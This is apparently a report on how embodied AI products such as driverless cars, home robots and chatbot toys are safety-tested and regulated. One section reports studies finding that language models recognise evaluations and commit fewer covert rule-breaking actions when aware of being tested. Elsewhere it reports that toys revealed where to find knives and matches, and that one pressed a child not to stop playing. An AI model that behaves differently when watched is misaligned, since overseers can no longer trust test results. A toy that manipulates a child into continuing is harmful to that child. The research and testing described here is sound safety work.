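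Even a perfect estimate would measure novelty rather than danger. A child in a dinosaur costume may be new to the record, but the robot may still stop for the child without difficulty. Pal and colleagues also propose a version that weights each kind of situation by its risk, but somebody would have to choose weights for kinds that nobody has seen.

The estimate is still useful as a warning. If each of the 100,000 robots meets a child once a day, 0.4% is 400 unfamiliar encounters a day. That rate is also 20 times the permitted miss rate of 0.02%, so even a robot that never failed in a familiar encounter could fail in only 1 out of 20 unfamiliar ones and stay within the limit.

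### School buses were already on the list

A familiar situation can also be dangerous. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to yield to school buses. But in the autumn of 2025, some cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

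Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes cars failing to stay stopped for school buses to a conflict between two reasonable functions. One kept the car stopped for a school bus, and the other moved it out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The functions had worked together without this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on. Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November and filed a recall in December.

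Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Lack of driving experience probably doesn't explain them, since Waymo's vehicles drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025).

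A longer list would not have helped here. To find situations missing from the list, the committee needs new members, more recordings or a search of injury reports. If a listed situation is poorly tested, laboratories need more variations and longer tests. Waymo's car would have passed a test that ended as soon as it stopped for the bus. The dragging in San Francisco also began after the car had stopped. Testers of the home robot should therefore leave the dummy in place and keep recording for a minute or two after the robot stops, in case it moves again.

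### Searching for failures automatically

Computers can find failures more efficiently with a targeted search than by running scenes at random. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a paper from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing happens, but near the limit of safe operation, the cars crash if the car in front brakes suddenly. The search concentrates on speeds and distances near that limit.

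1. Engineers choose what the computer may vary, such as the child's path, the light and the position of a towel, and set a realistic range for each.
2. They choose a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the robot and the child.
3. The computer simulates several hundred varied scenes and ranks them by score.
4. It makes small changes to the scenes with the smallest distances, runs them again and keeps the changes that brought the robot closer. It repeats this until the robot hits the child or the budget runs out.
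5. It starts again from different scenes, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure.
6. Engineers discard impossible scenes, group similar failures and repeat some of them with a real robot and a dummy.

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a simpler approach, which draws more test cases from the extreme ends of each parameter's range. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a method that finds failures and estimates how often they would occur. The estimate matters because 500 failures found in a search may all be versions of one event that happens once a century.

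A learned camera model makes step 4 harder. If the robot stops 40 cm from the child in every scene except the one where it fails to recognize the child, the computer can't use the distances to choose which scene to try next. The model's score for "child ahead" would be more useful, because the computer could look for scenes that lower it from 0.9 to 0.6 and then below the threshold of 0.5. A laboratory would need the maker's permission to read that score.

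Results so far are mixed. In the driving experiments by Klück and colleagues, described earlier, search-based tests did worse than three-way combinations. Cruise's investigation after the San Francisco crash shows how hard it can be to find rare failures in practice. The company reviewed its driving data and ran extensive simulations to find out when its cars might wrongly pull over again. Even though Cruise knew what it was looking for, the review took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare, and the resulting estimate still spanned a factor of ten.

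A search can vary only what engineers have built into the simulator. It might usefully find that low sun, a patterned rug and a towel together make the camera model fail, but it would never find that parents use a laundry basket as a gate.

### Sampling real use instead of listing it

A protocol doesn't need a complete list of unsafe situations if its tests are a fair sample of real use, such as the five-month pilot with 100 families. The pilot can include blankets, baby walkers and floor naps even if nobody listed them beforehand. A limit on the total failure rate can therefore cover causes that the committee never identified.

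However, the committee must count the right thing in its sample. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that testers can measure failures per trip, per scenario or per mile, and that this choice guides how they should collect data. If the committee counts only encounters in which a child is in the robot's path, it will overlook the removal of the laundry basket. It would include that case if it counted every injury and near miss per hour of use.

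*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that unusual situations may also cluster by date, weather or public events. Suppose the robot misses 2% of children wearing Halloween masks, which children wear on one day a year. Averaged over the year, this adds only about 0.00005 to the miss rate, a quarter of what is permitted. But if all 100,000 robots each met a masked child that day, there would be 2,000 misses and about 20 serious injuries. A five-month trial that began in January would not include Halloween.

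### Restricting where and when the product operates

Restrictions can take effect quickly, even before engineers have found a remedy. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather-related restrictions the same day. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

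Both restrictions addressed problems that Waymo had already discovered. A maker may also not want a restriction. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and was still asking in January 2026.

A broad restriction can prevent accidents that nobody has thought of. If the home robot ran only when the flat was empty, it could not hit a child, catch a sleeper's hair or become part of a game. It could still move laundry, but it could not bring anyone tea. The restriction also depends on knowing that the flat is empty. A robot that fails to recognize a person asleep on the floor may also classify the flat as empty, so the owner should have to confirm that nobody is home.

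### Responding safely to the unfamiliar

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that driverless cars will need to cope with situations they have never encountered. A product can do this without understanding the situation if it detects that something is unfamiliar and responds safely. Cruise's car partly succeeded. Shortly before the impact, its software detected something in the road that it could not classify, treated it as a possible person and began to brake.

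The car then caused the harm by pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman describes this as a stable stop, with no guarantee that the risk is minimal. Staying still can also cause harm. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and snarled traffic across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

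Asking a person for help can fail too. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

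This reply works better at home than on the road. The robot is slow and stable, so stopping is usually safe, and needless stops are only a nuisance. Suppose it notices 95% of unfamiliar encounters and mistakes 1% of familiar ones for unfamiliar. In 10,000 encounters, 40 of them unfamiliar, it would stop correctly 38 times and needlessly about 100 times. A family with one encounter a day would see three or four needless stops a year. But the robot would also miss two unfamiliar encounters, which could be enough to use up the entire permitted miss rate of 1 in 5,000.

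Those two are difficult because a camera model can give a wrong label a high score. If it scores a child under a blanket highly as "laundry", its output won't make the robot stop. The robot therefore also needs protection that doesn't depend on recognition, such as the contact bumper and a low speed. By the earlier force calculation, hitting a child who is sitting still produces about 87 N at 0.2 m/s, compared with 217 N at 0.5 m/s.

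A laboratory can test these responses without listing every possible cause. It could cover a camera, cut off the network connection or place an object the maker has never seen in the robot's path. Each time, the robot should stop and stay stopped until an adult confirms that it may move. An adult should be able to push the robot away by hand, in case a wheel has stopped on a child's fingers. The laboratory should also check that a person lying on the floor can reach the stop button, because the woman in Changwon looked for the power switch while the vacuum cleaner kept running.

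## How are products tested when they talk or take spoken instructions?

People rarely phrase a spoken request the same way twice, so a product they can talk to has to handle unfamiliar wording almost every day. Older talking toys were easier to check. In 2015 Mattel sold Hello Barbie, a doll that sent a child's speech over the internet and played the most suitable of several thousand prewritten lines, all of which reviewers could have read. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, contrasts the doll with toys now on sale, which compose a new answer to each question.

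### From speech to an answer or a movement

In a typical talking toy, a microphone records the child and speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The toy company's software adds instructions, such as "you are a cheerful bear talking to a five-year-old", and often the conversation so far. A language model, usually on another company's servers, then builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random. A filter may block the reply before the toy speaks it.

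Each stage can go wrong. Miko 3, a toy in the PIRG tests, sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it talked about celebrations in that game, even with the user's age set to five. Testers who typed questions straight into the language model would have missed this fault.

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A second model may first break the job into steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection around such models, from reasoning about whether an action is safe to simpler systems that avoid collisions.

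No committee can list everything people might say to these products. Just 1,000 common words can form 10¹⁵ five-word sequences. Even if only one in a million made sense, there would be a billion instructions, and each could follow a different conversation.

Whether a spoken instruction is safe can depend on who is nearby. Suppose a parent puts a cup of hot tea on the home robot's tray and says "Take this to the sofa." The request is fine if another adult is sitting there, but not if the one-year-old is standing on the sofa alone, within reach of the tray. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) separates "physical action safety", such as avoiding obstacles and limiting force, from "semantic action safety", which means respecting common-sense limits in ordinary surroundings. Taking hot tea to the baby would fail on semantic safety even if the robot moved gently and hit nothing.

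### Four talking toys in 2025

For the 2025 report, PIRG's researchers bought four toys that cost less than $200 each. They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised sex, drugs and violence in various ways. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and others after ten minutes to an hour of talking.

| Toy | Age range given | Dangerous objects | Mature topics in long conversations |
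|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | 3–12 | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen | 5–10 | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered a few prompts at most |
| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | None | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sexually explicit topics in detail |
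| Robot MINI, a plastic robot | None | Could not stay online long enough to test | Could not stay online long enough to test |

In short exchanges, all three working toys tended to avoid mature topics, so a five-minute test would have made Kumma look much safer than it was. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Murray and colleagues advise parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child.

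The researchers also told the toys that it was time for the researchers to leave. Miko 3 sometimes objected, and when a researcher said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. A test that covered only forbidden topics would not have recorded this as a problem.

One recorded failure is enough to prove that a toy can fail, so the findings about Kumma are solid, but they don't show how often it would fail with a child. The researchers call the answers a sample because the toys sometimes answered the same question differently. The testers were also adults, who pressed some topics harder than most children would, and a language model may answer differently if the wording suggests an adult. Kumma's owner could also switch to other companies' language models, one of which produced the especially detailed account of lighting a match. Results for the default model are therefore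 weak evidence of how the others behave.

### The 2026 tests

Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews media for families, tested the toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. Its researchers combined set questions with free play. In its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the organization rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate, including risky advice and content about self-harm and drugs.

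In Common Sense Media's survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. The organization concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. That is plausible, since a third of these parents were unsure, but the 4% and the 27% measure different things. The 4% is a share of parents, while the 27% is a share of the toys' answers, many of them to questions chosen to cause trouble. The 27% would have been lower for the same toys if the researchers had asked for more jokes and animal noises.

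PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's plastic bunny both talked explicitly about sex and explained where to find things such as knives in a home. Their filters again became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Ropet robotic pet took photographs unexpectedly, including in a mode that its maker says prevents them.

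### What makers, shops and lawmakers did

Kumma's improvement followed pressure from its supplier. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the 2025 report came out, and that FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. FoloToy changed the toy after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). Alilo promised a detailed review in December 2025, after a follow-up round of PIRG tests, but its bunny failed again a year later. A maker's claim to have fixed a problem is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

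California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans the sale and manufacture of toys with "companion chatbots" for children under 16 until 2031. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) gives 1 January as the starting date. The definition refers to human-like replies, meeting a user's social needs and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A toy that retains nothing between conversations might fall outside this definition, so a laboratory may need to test what a toy retains. The ban would not cover the home robot, however much the child talked to it, because it is not a toy.

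On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that in early December Amazon told brands they needed prior approval and had to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Ulanoff's *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026) reports that Amazon was also withdrawing many toys already on sale. A shop can act much faster than a standards committee, but anyone who approves talking toys still needs a test, and the existing toy standard offers little help with speech.

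### What toy standards require of speech

The mandatory American toy standard, ASTM F963, deals mainly with what a toy is made of and how it can physically injure a child. ASTM International's *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* (2023) covers hazards in normal use and after reasonably foreseeable abuse, but does not claim to cover every conceivable hazard. The latest changes ASTM International lists concern batteries, expanding materials, projectiles and sound levels, among other things. A talking toy can therefore fail a test for being too loud, but none of the listed changes concern what it says.

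Other documents leave much of the same gap. Robot standards exclude toys, and ASTM's guide to connected products defines safety in terms of physical contact. The EU's new toy regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires makers to consider the risks that digitally connected toys pose to children's mental health, though this does not yet amount to a test. The Toy Association, the American industry's trade group, is drafting voluntary guidelines on AI with its members. These could arrive sooner than a standard, but the companies that would follow them are helping to write them.

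### Benchmarks for robots

AI researchers have made more progress on written tests for robots. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. The best-known one for common-sense physical safety is ASIMOV, which Google DeepMind first published in March 2025 and built partly from hospital injury records. Its second version has three parts.

| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | What the model receives | What it has to do |
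|---|---|---|
| Injury | A written scenario | Judge the risk, for example by choosing the most likely injury from a list |
| Constraints | A task and the limits of a particular robot | Stay within limits such as force, reach or load |
| Video | Video of a developing danger | Recognize the danger as it develops |

Multiple-choice questions are simple to grade because each answer either matches the key or doesn't. In a constraints item for the home robot, testers might show the model a full basket of wet laundry, state the 5 kg load limit and ask whether the robot may carry the basket. The score is the share of items on which the model breaks a limit.

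No leading model tested in 2025 got that share below 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together, according to *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing autonomous robots. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Developers have since released several stronger generations, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside Gemini Robotics 2. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without certifying a whole robot or settling what that robot may do in a particular place. *ARC* proposes its own system to fill this gap, but the objection is sound, because a robot needs different permissions in a kitchen with a gas hob and a toddler than in an empty office.

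Another benchmark, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing actions. Language models plan 750 household tasks, many of them hazardous, in a simulated home. Yin and colleagues grade the plans by checking the state of the simulated room afterwards and by asking a language model to judge them. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks described in detail. These results are also old, but the double grading is worth copying because a plan can look sensible and still leave the hob on.

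### Do written answers predict what a robot does?

A written question tests only part of what a home robot must do to keep tea away from a child. The robot has to notice the child, judge that the situation is dangerous and then move correctly, but a written question skips the first step by stating that a child is there. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the robot gets all three right about 97% of the time.

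*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, notes that text benchmarks cover few consequences of physical actions, and that safety scores from simulation may not carry over to real robots. It also points out that simulators reset the scene after each trial. This hides whether a robot can recover from a mistake, such as spilling tea on a floor where a child crawls.

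A wrong written answer is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, since a model that doesn't know tea can scald is unlikely to handle it safely. A right answer is weaker evidence of how the model will behave. The committee could use written tests to reject unsuitable models cheaply, then test the rest in a room.

### One test item for the home robot

A test item could pair the spoken instruction "Take this to the sofa" with an open cup. The robot can't see whether a drink is hot, so the committee treats every open cup as hot tea.

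| Who speaks | Who is on the sofa | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Another adult | Deliver the cup |
| Adult | One-year-old alone | Keep the tray at least 1 m from the child and ask the adult to take the cup |
| Visiting four-year-old | Adult | Ask the adult on the sofa before moving |
| Visiting four-year-old | One-year-old alone | Stay still and call an adult |

The laboratory uses a child-sized dummy, a cup of warm coloured water and recorded voices played at a set volume. The recordings include different accents and wordings, and real speech from four-year-olds, which may be harder for software to recognise than adult speech. Testers measure the smallest distance between the tray and the dummy and record everything the robot says. The test in the first row detects a robot that passes the other tests by refusing every request.

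The permitted failure rate for the second row follows from the same kind of calculation as the permitted miss rate. Suppose a parent sends an open cup to a sofa with only the child on it once a month, or 12 times in 730 operating hours, and that 1 in 10 wrong deliveries causes a serious scald. The committee gives this hazard a tenth of the total allowance of one serious injury per million hours. The permitted failure rate is then

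0.0000001 / (12/730 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00006,

or about 1 in 16,000 requests. Showing this takes about 49,000 trials without a failure, which at 48 runs a day would keep the laboratory busy for more than 1,000 working days.

Most of these trials don't need a moving robot. The laboratory can feed recorded speech and camera images into the robot's software and check where it plans to go. At five seconds each, 49,000 trials take one computer about three days. They count as separate trials only if the rooms and recordings are varied enough. The laboratory then repeats some of the trials with the real robot to check that it follows its plan.

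Adding a lid would reduce the testing even further. If closed cups cut the chance of a serious scald from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the permitted failure rate rises to about 1 in 160. The laboratory could demonstrate that with about 490 physical runs in a little over ten days.

### Repeated runs and long conversations

A protocol has to specify how many times testers ask each question, because a product can answer the same question differently each time. If a toy gives a dangerous answer to a question 1 time in 20, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. Asking 59 times in separate conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

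The test protocol must also set the length of each conversation. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10% in a conversation with 10 replies and 63% in one with 100. The risk grows with length even if the safeguards never weaken, and PIRG found that some do. The test report should therefore state the minute at which each failure occurred. If most failures occur after 40 minutes, the maker could end conversations after 20.

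Not every bad answer is equally serious, so each class needs its own limit. These classes and rates are only an illustration for a toy, counted over hour-long test conversations that include difficult topics:

| Severity | Example | Tolerated rate | Conversations needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Tells a young child where to find matches, or gives sexually explicit answers | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
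| Moderate | Presses the child not to stop playing | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Minor | Gives an answer too complicated for the child's age | 1 in 20 | 59 |

Fifty toys running at once could complete 2,995 hour-long conversations in about 60 hours, with recorded or computer-generated voices asking the questions. Some parents would consider even one severe failure in 1,000 conversations too many. Others might object to the toys' answers about religion, which PIRG also recorded. Families disagree so much about religion that a setting for parents is probably better than a pass criterion.

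### Who grades the answers

Trained people, a language model with written grading rules, or both usually assign each answer to a class. High agreement between graders can be misleading when harmful answers are rare.

Suppose two people grade the same 200 answers. Both mark 6 as harmful, each marks another 4 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 186. They agree on 96% of the answers, but on only 6 of the 14 that either of them marked as harmful. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

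κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each grader marks 5% as harmful, so *p*ₑ = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and κ is about 0.58. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.58, the toy's result could depend on which grader the laboratory used. The committee should add worked examples to the grading rules and have the graders try again. Until their agreement improves, the committee could count an answer as severe if either grader does.

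People cannot grade 3,000 hours of conversation cheaply, so a language model will probably do most of it. The laboratory needs to know what share of harmful answers this automatic grader catches. If it catches 90%, then 300 conversations with no detected failures show a failure rate below about 1.1% instead of 1%. This small correction assumes that the grader misses answers at random. A grader built on the same model as the toy may miss the same kinds of answers that the toy gets wrong, so people should also check a random sample of the answers it accepts.

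### Models that recognize a test

Some language models can tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models misbehaved less the more aware they were. Part of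 the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

These experiments used text-based tasks, so it is uncertain how much of the effect carries over to a teddy bear or a laundry robot. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because toys use the same commercial language models. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model could learn to recognize a safety test without anyone intending it. Inspecting the maker's code would then not reveal the problem.

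A list of 50 blunt questions about knives and matches is a poor laboratory test because children don't talk like that, so the product may recognize it as a test. Testers should work difficult questions into ordinary play, using wording from recorded conversations that families have agreed to share. The home robot needs a furnished room because it may also recognize a test when its camera shows a dummy on a bare floor between white walls.

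The laboratory can also measure the difference by running the sofa item 500 times in its test room and 500 times in borrowed flats, with the same dummy and voices. If the robot brings tea to the dummy twice in the test room and 15 times in the flats, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The robot might have recognised that it was being tested, or the lighting in the flats might have been harder for it. In either case, the committee should judge the robot by its results in the flats.

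## Can tests alone decide approval, and what happens when the software changes?

Each test so far produces a number, such as two wrong deliveries in 500. Somebody still has to decide whether the results together justify selling the robot. One way to organize that decision is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988.

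### A small safety case for the home robot

Suppose the maker states that the robot will carry laundry and closed cups in a flat where a one-year-old lives, and will slow to 0.2 m/s near the child. The claim is that it causes at most one serious injury to the child per million operating hours. The argument runs the earlier injury calculation in reverse, multiplying the encounters per hour by the miss rate and the chance that a miss causes a serious injury:

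0.5 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | An assessor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 encounters an hour | A month of recordings from 100 homes | A child who makes a game of stopping the robot could raise this to 5 |
| At most 1 miss in 500 encounters | 1,500 laboratory trials without a miss | The dummy was never under a blanket |
| At most 1 serious injury in 1,000 misses | Force measurements, and spill tests with closed cups | The force limits come from adults, and the robot slows down only if it knows the child is near |

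A laboratory can test the second row and part of the third, but not the first, because it depends on the family. If the first objection is right, the estimated risk is ten times the claimed risk. The maker could respond by making the robot return to its dock for the rest of the day after it first stops for the child. The tests would not have prompted that change, because the robot had passed them.

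A more serious objection is that the argument counts only injuries to a child in the robot's path. If the robot removes a laundry basket that was keeping the child from a hot oven, the formula doesn't count the added risk. The maker needs a separate argument about which objects the robot may move. Safety engineers call such an objection a "defeater", and an honest safety case lists any that remain unanswered.

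### UL 4600

UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020, builds on this idea. It covers products that operate without human supervision, mainly vehicles. It prescribes no particular tests or pass criteria. The maker has to write a safety case, have someone independent assess it, and track measurements during use that would reveal a false assumption. For the home robot, one such measurement would be how many times a day it stops for the child.

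Much of UL 4600 consists of long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the maker to consider. These lists help a team that has overlooked a hazard, such as people lying on the floor. The standard lets the maker choose the safety level and justify it, so two products could both conform and carry quite different risks.

UL 4600 is voluntary. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US House of Representatives committee that conforming to the industry's own standards for best practice was the only viable way to achieve safety. Koopman is one of UL 4600's main authors, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

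### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles, both with the same technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and the other participating countries recognize the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country in this group decides separately whether and how to write the template into law.

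| Part of the rules | What the maker does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manages safety from development until after the sale | Audits the system |
| Simulation, track tests and road tests | Runs the tests and documents the limits of each simulator | Judges whether the test environments are credible |
| Safety case | Argues, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains | Assesses the argument, and may run tests to confirm it |
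| In-service monitoring | Reports serious events and revises its list of hazards | Receives the reports and can follow them up |

Vehicles must also carry a recorder for safety data. The driving requirements are broad. For example, a vehicle must not cause collisions and must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UN Regulation No. 157 gives reaction times for such a driver, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, found no numerical performance requirements in the draft.

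This was deliberate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The global template needed only the forum's vote to become official, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, but it isn't binding until a country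 adopts it.

The guidance may arrive later than the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) says the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, so the first applicants could be working from a draft. The draft adds no obligations. It covers how to structure a safety case, how authorities might run confirmatory tests and which events makers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposed clarification that the guidance's examples would not be compulsory and that authorities would assess each safety case on its own merits.

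That leaves authorities a lot of discretion, and the regulation's text does not always guide them in using it. According to document summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in October 2026 that some requirements have no assessment instructions and some assessment instructions match no requirement.

### The case for fixed tests

Anyone with a sloping board can check whether a kettle tips over at 10°. The test costs little, its results can be compared directly between kettles, and a maker can't deny that its kettle fell over. With a safety case, however, a skilled writer may be able to explain away a bad result.

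The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, made this argument in detail in its comments on the draft template. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable because carmakers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance objects that nobody has defined how well a "competent and careful" driver drives or how a carmaker could show that its system is equally good. The draft also requires carmakers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many are enough, which the Alliance says creates "an infinite test space".

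The Alliance's other objections concern the assessors. The draft does not specify how often audits take place, what qualifications auditors need, how long an approval may take or how a maker can appeal. It also leaves unclear whether the independent reviewer of a safety case must come from outside the company. The Alliance doubts that any country can currently assess safety cases as thoroughly as the draft proposes.

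Carmakers would bear much of the cost of these rules, and the Alliance's support for tests is inconsistent. It also objects that the authorities' own confirmatory tests are poorly defined and might duplicate the makers' work, and suggests auditing the makers' testing instead. But its complaint about the human benchmark is fair, because one country could approve a car that another rejects if their authorities have different drivers in mind. The Alliance still supported adopting the template.

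### The case for safety cases

A fixed test covers only what its writers thought of, and the maker knows more about its product's weaknesses than any committee. A maker can also pass a fixed test with a design that works for little else. A safety case has to explain why good laboratory results will carry over to homes, so the maker must write down assumptions it could otherwise leave unstated, such as how often a child gets in the way. An assessor can challenge those assumptions before the product is sold, and in-service monitoring can check them afterwards.

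The last advantage is real only if the maker is candid and the assessor is competent. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk, but that the people who prepared the actual one had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The review also criticized the independent adviser.

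Lawsuits can also discourage candour. The Alliance warns that American courts could make carmakers hand over their safety cases and internal analyses, and it asks for protection against these being used as admissions. A maker that expects its list of unanswered objections to appear in court has a reason to record fewer of them. Some protection may therefore be worthwhile, provided it doesn't hide known dangers from injured people.

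China is combining the two approaches in a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026. In January, it had told the UN's working party that its national rules would be more detailed. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports that the standard sets requirements for specific scenarios. Compliance involves a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on roads.

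The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, is cautious about the UN rules. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework, and the federation expects the true test to come from experience on the road.

The Chinese arrangement seems the better model for household products as well. Fixed tests would set a minimum, and a robot that hit the dummy would fail whatever its maker argued. A robot that passed would still need a safety case for what the tests left out, such as the basket in the doorway. Random checks like Euro NCAP's would make it harder for the maker to prepare only for the fixed tests.

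### Could a small maker or a consumer authority manage this?

Suppose the home robot's safety case costs €300,000 to write, have assessed and keep up to date. This adds €3 to the cost of each robot for a maker that sells 100,000, but €150 for a small company that sells 2,000. The small company might drop the product or write a poor safety case.

The authority would have a harder time. If one assessor needs six weeks per product, a team of ten can assess about 75 products a year, far fewer than the number of new connected appliances and toys. CPSC staff already expected a shortage of AI experts. Consumer authorities in the United States and the EU also don't approve most products before sale, so copying the UN system would require new legal powers as well as more staff.

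A lighter version could work. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation already requires makers to analyse their products' risks and keep technical documentation for ten years. A standards committee could turn this into a short safety case by writing the argument common to all laundry robots, including the encounter rate and the chance of injury. A small maker would then add its own test results and explain where its robot differs. Each year, authorities could read a random sample of these safety cases, along with those for any robots that had seriously injured someone.

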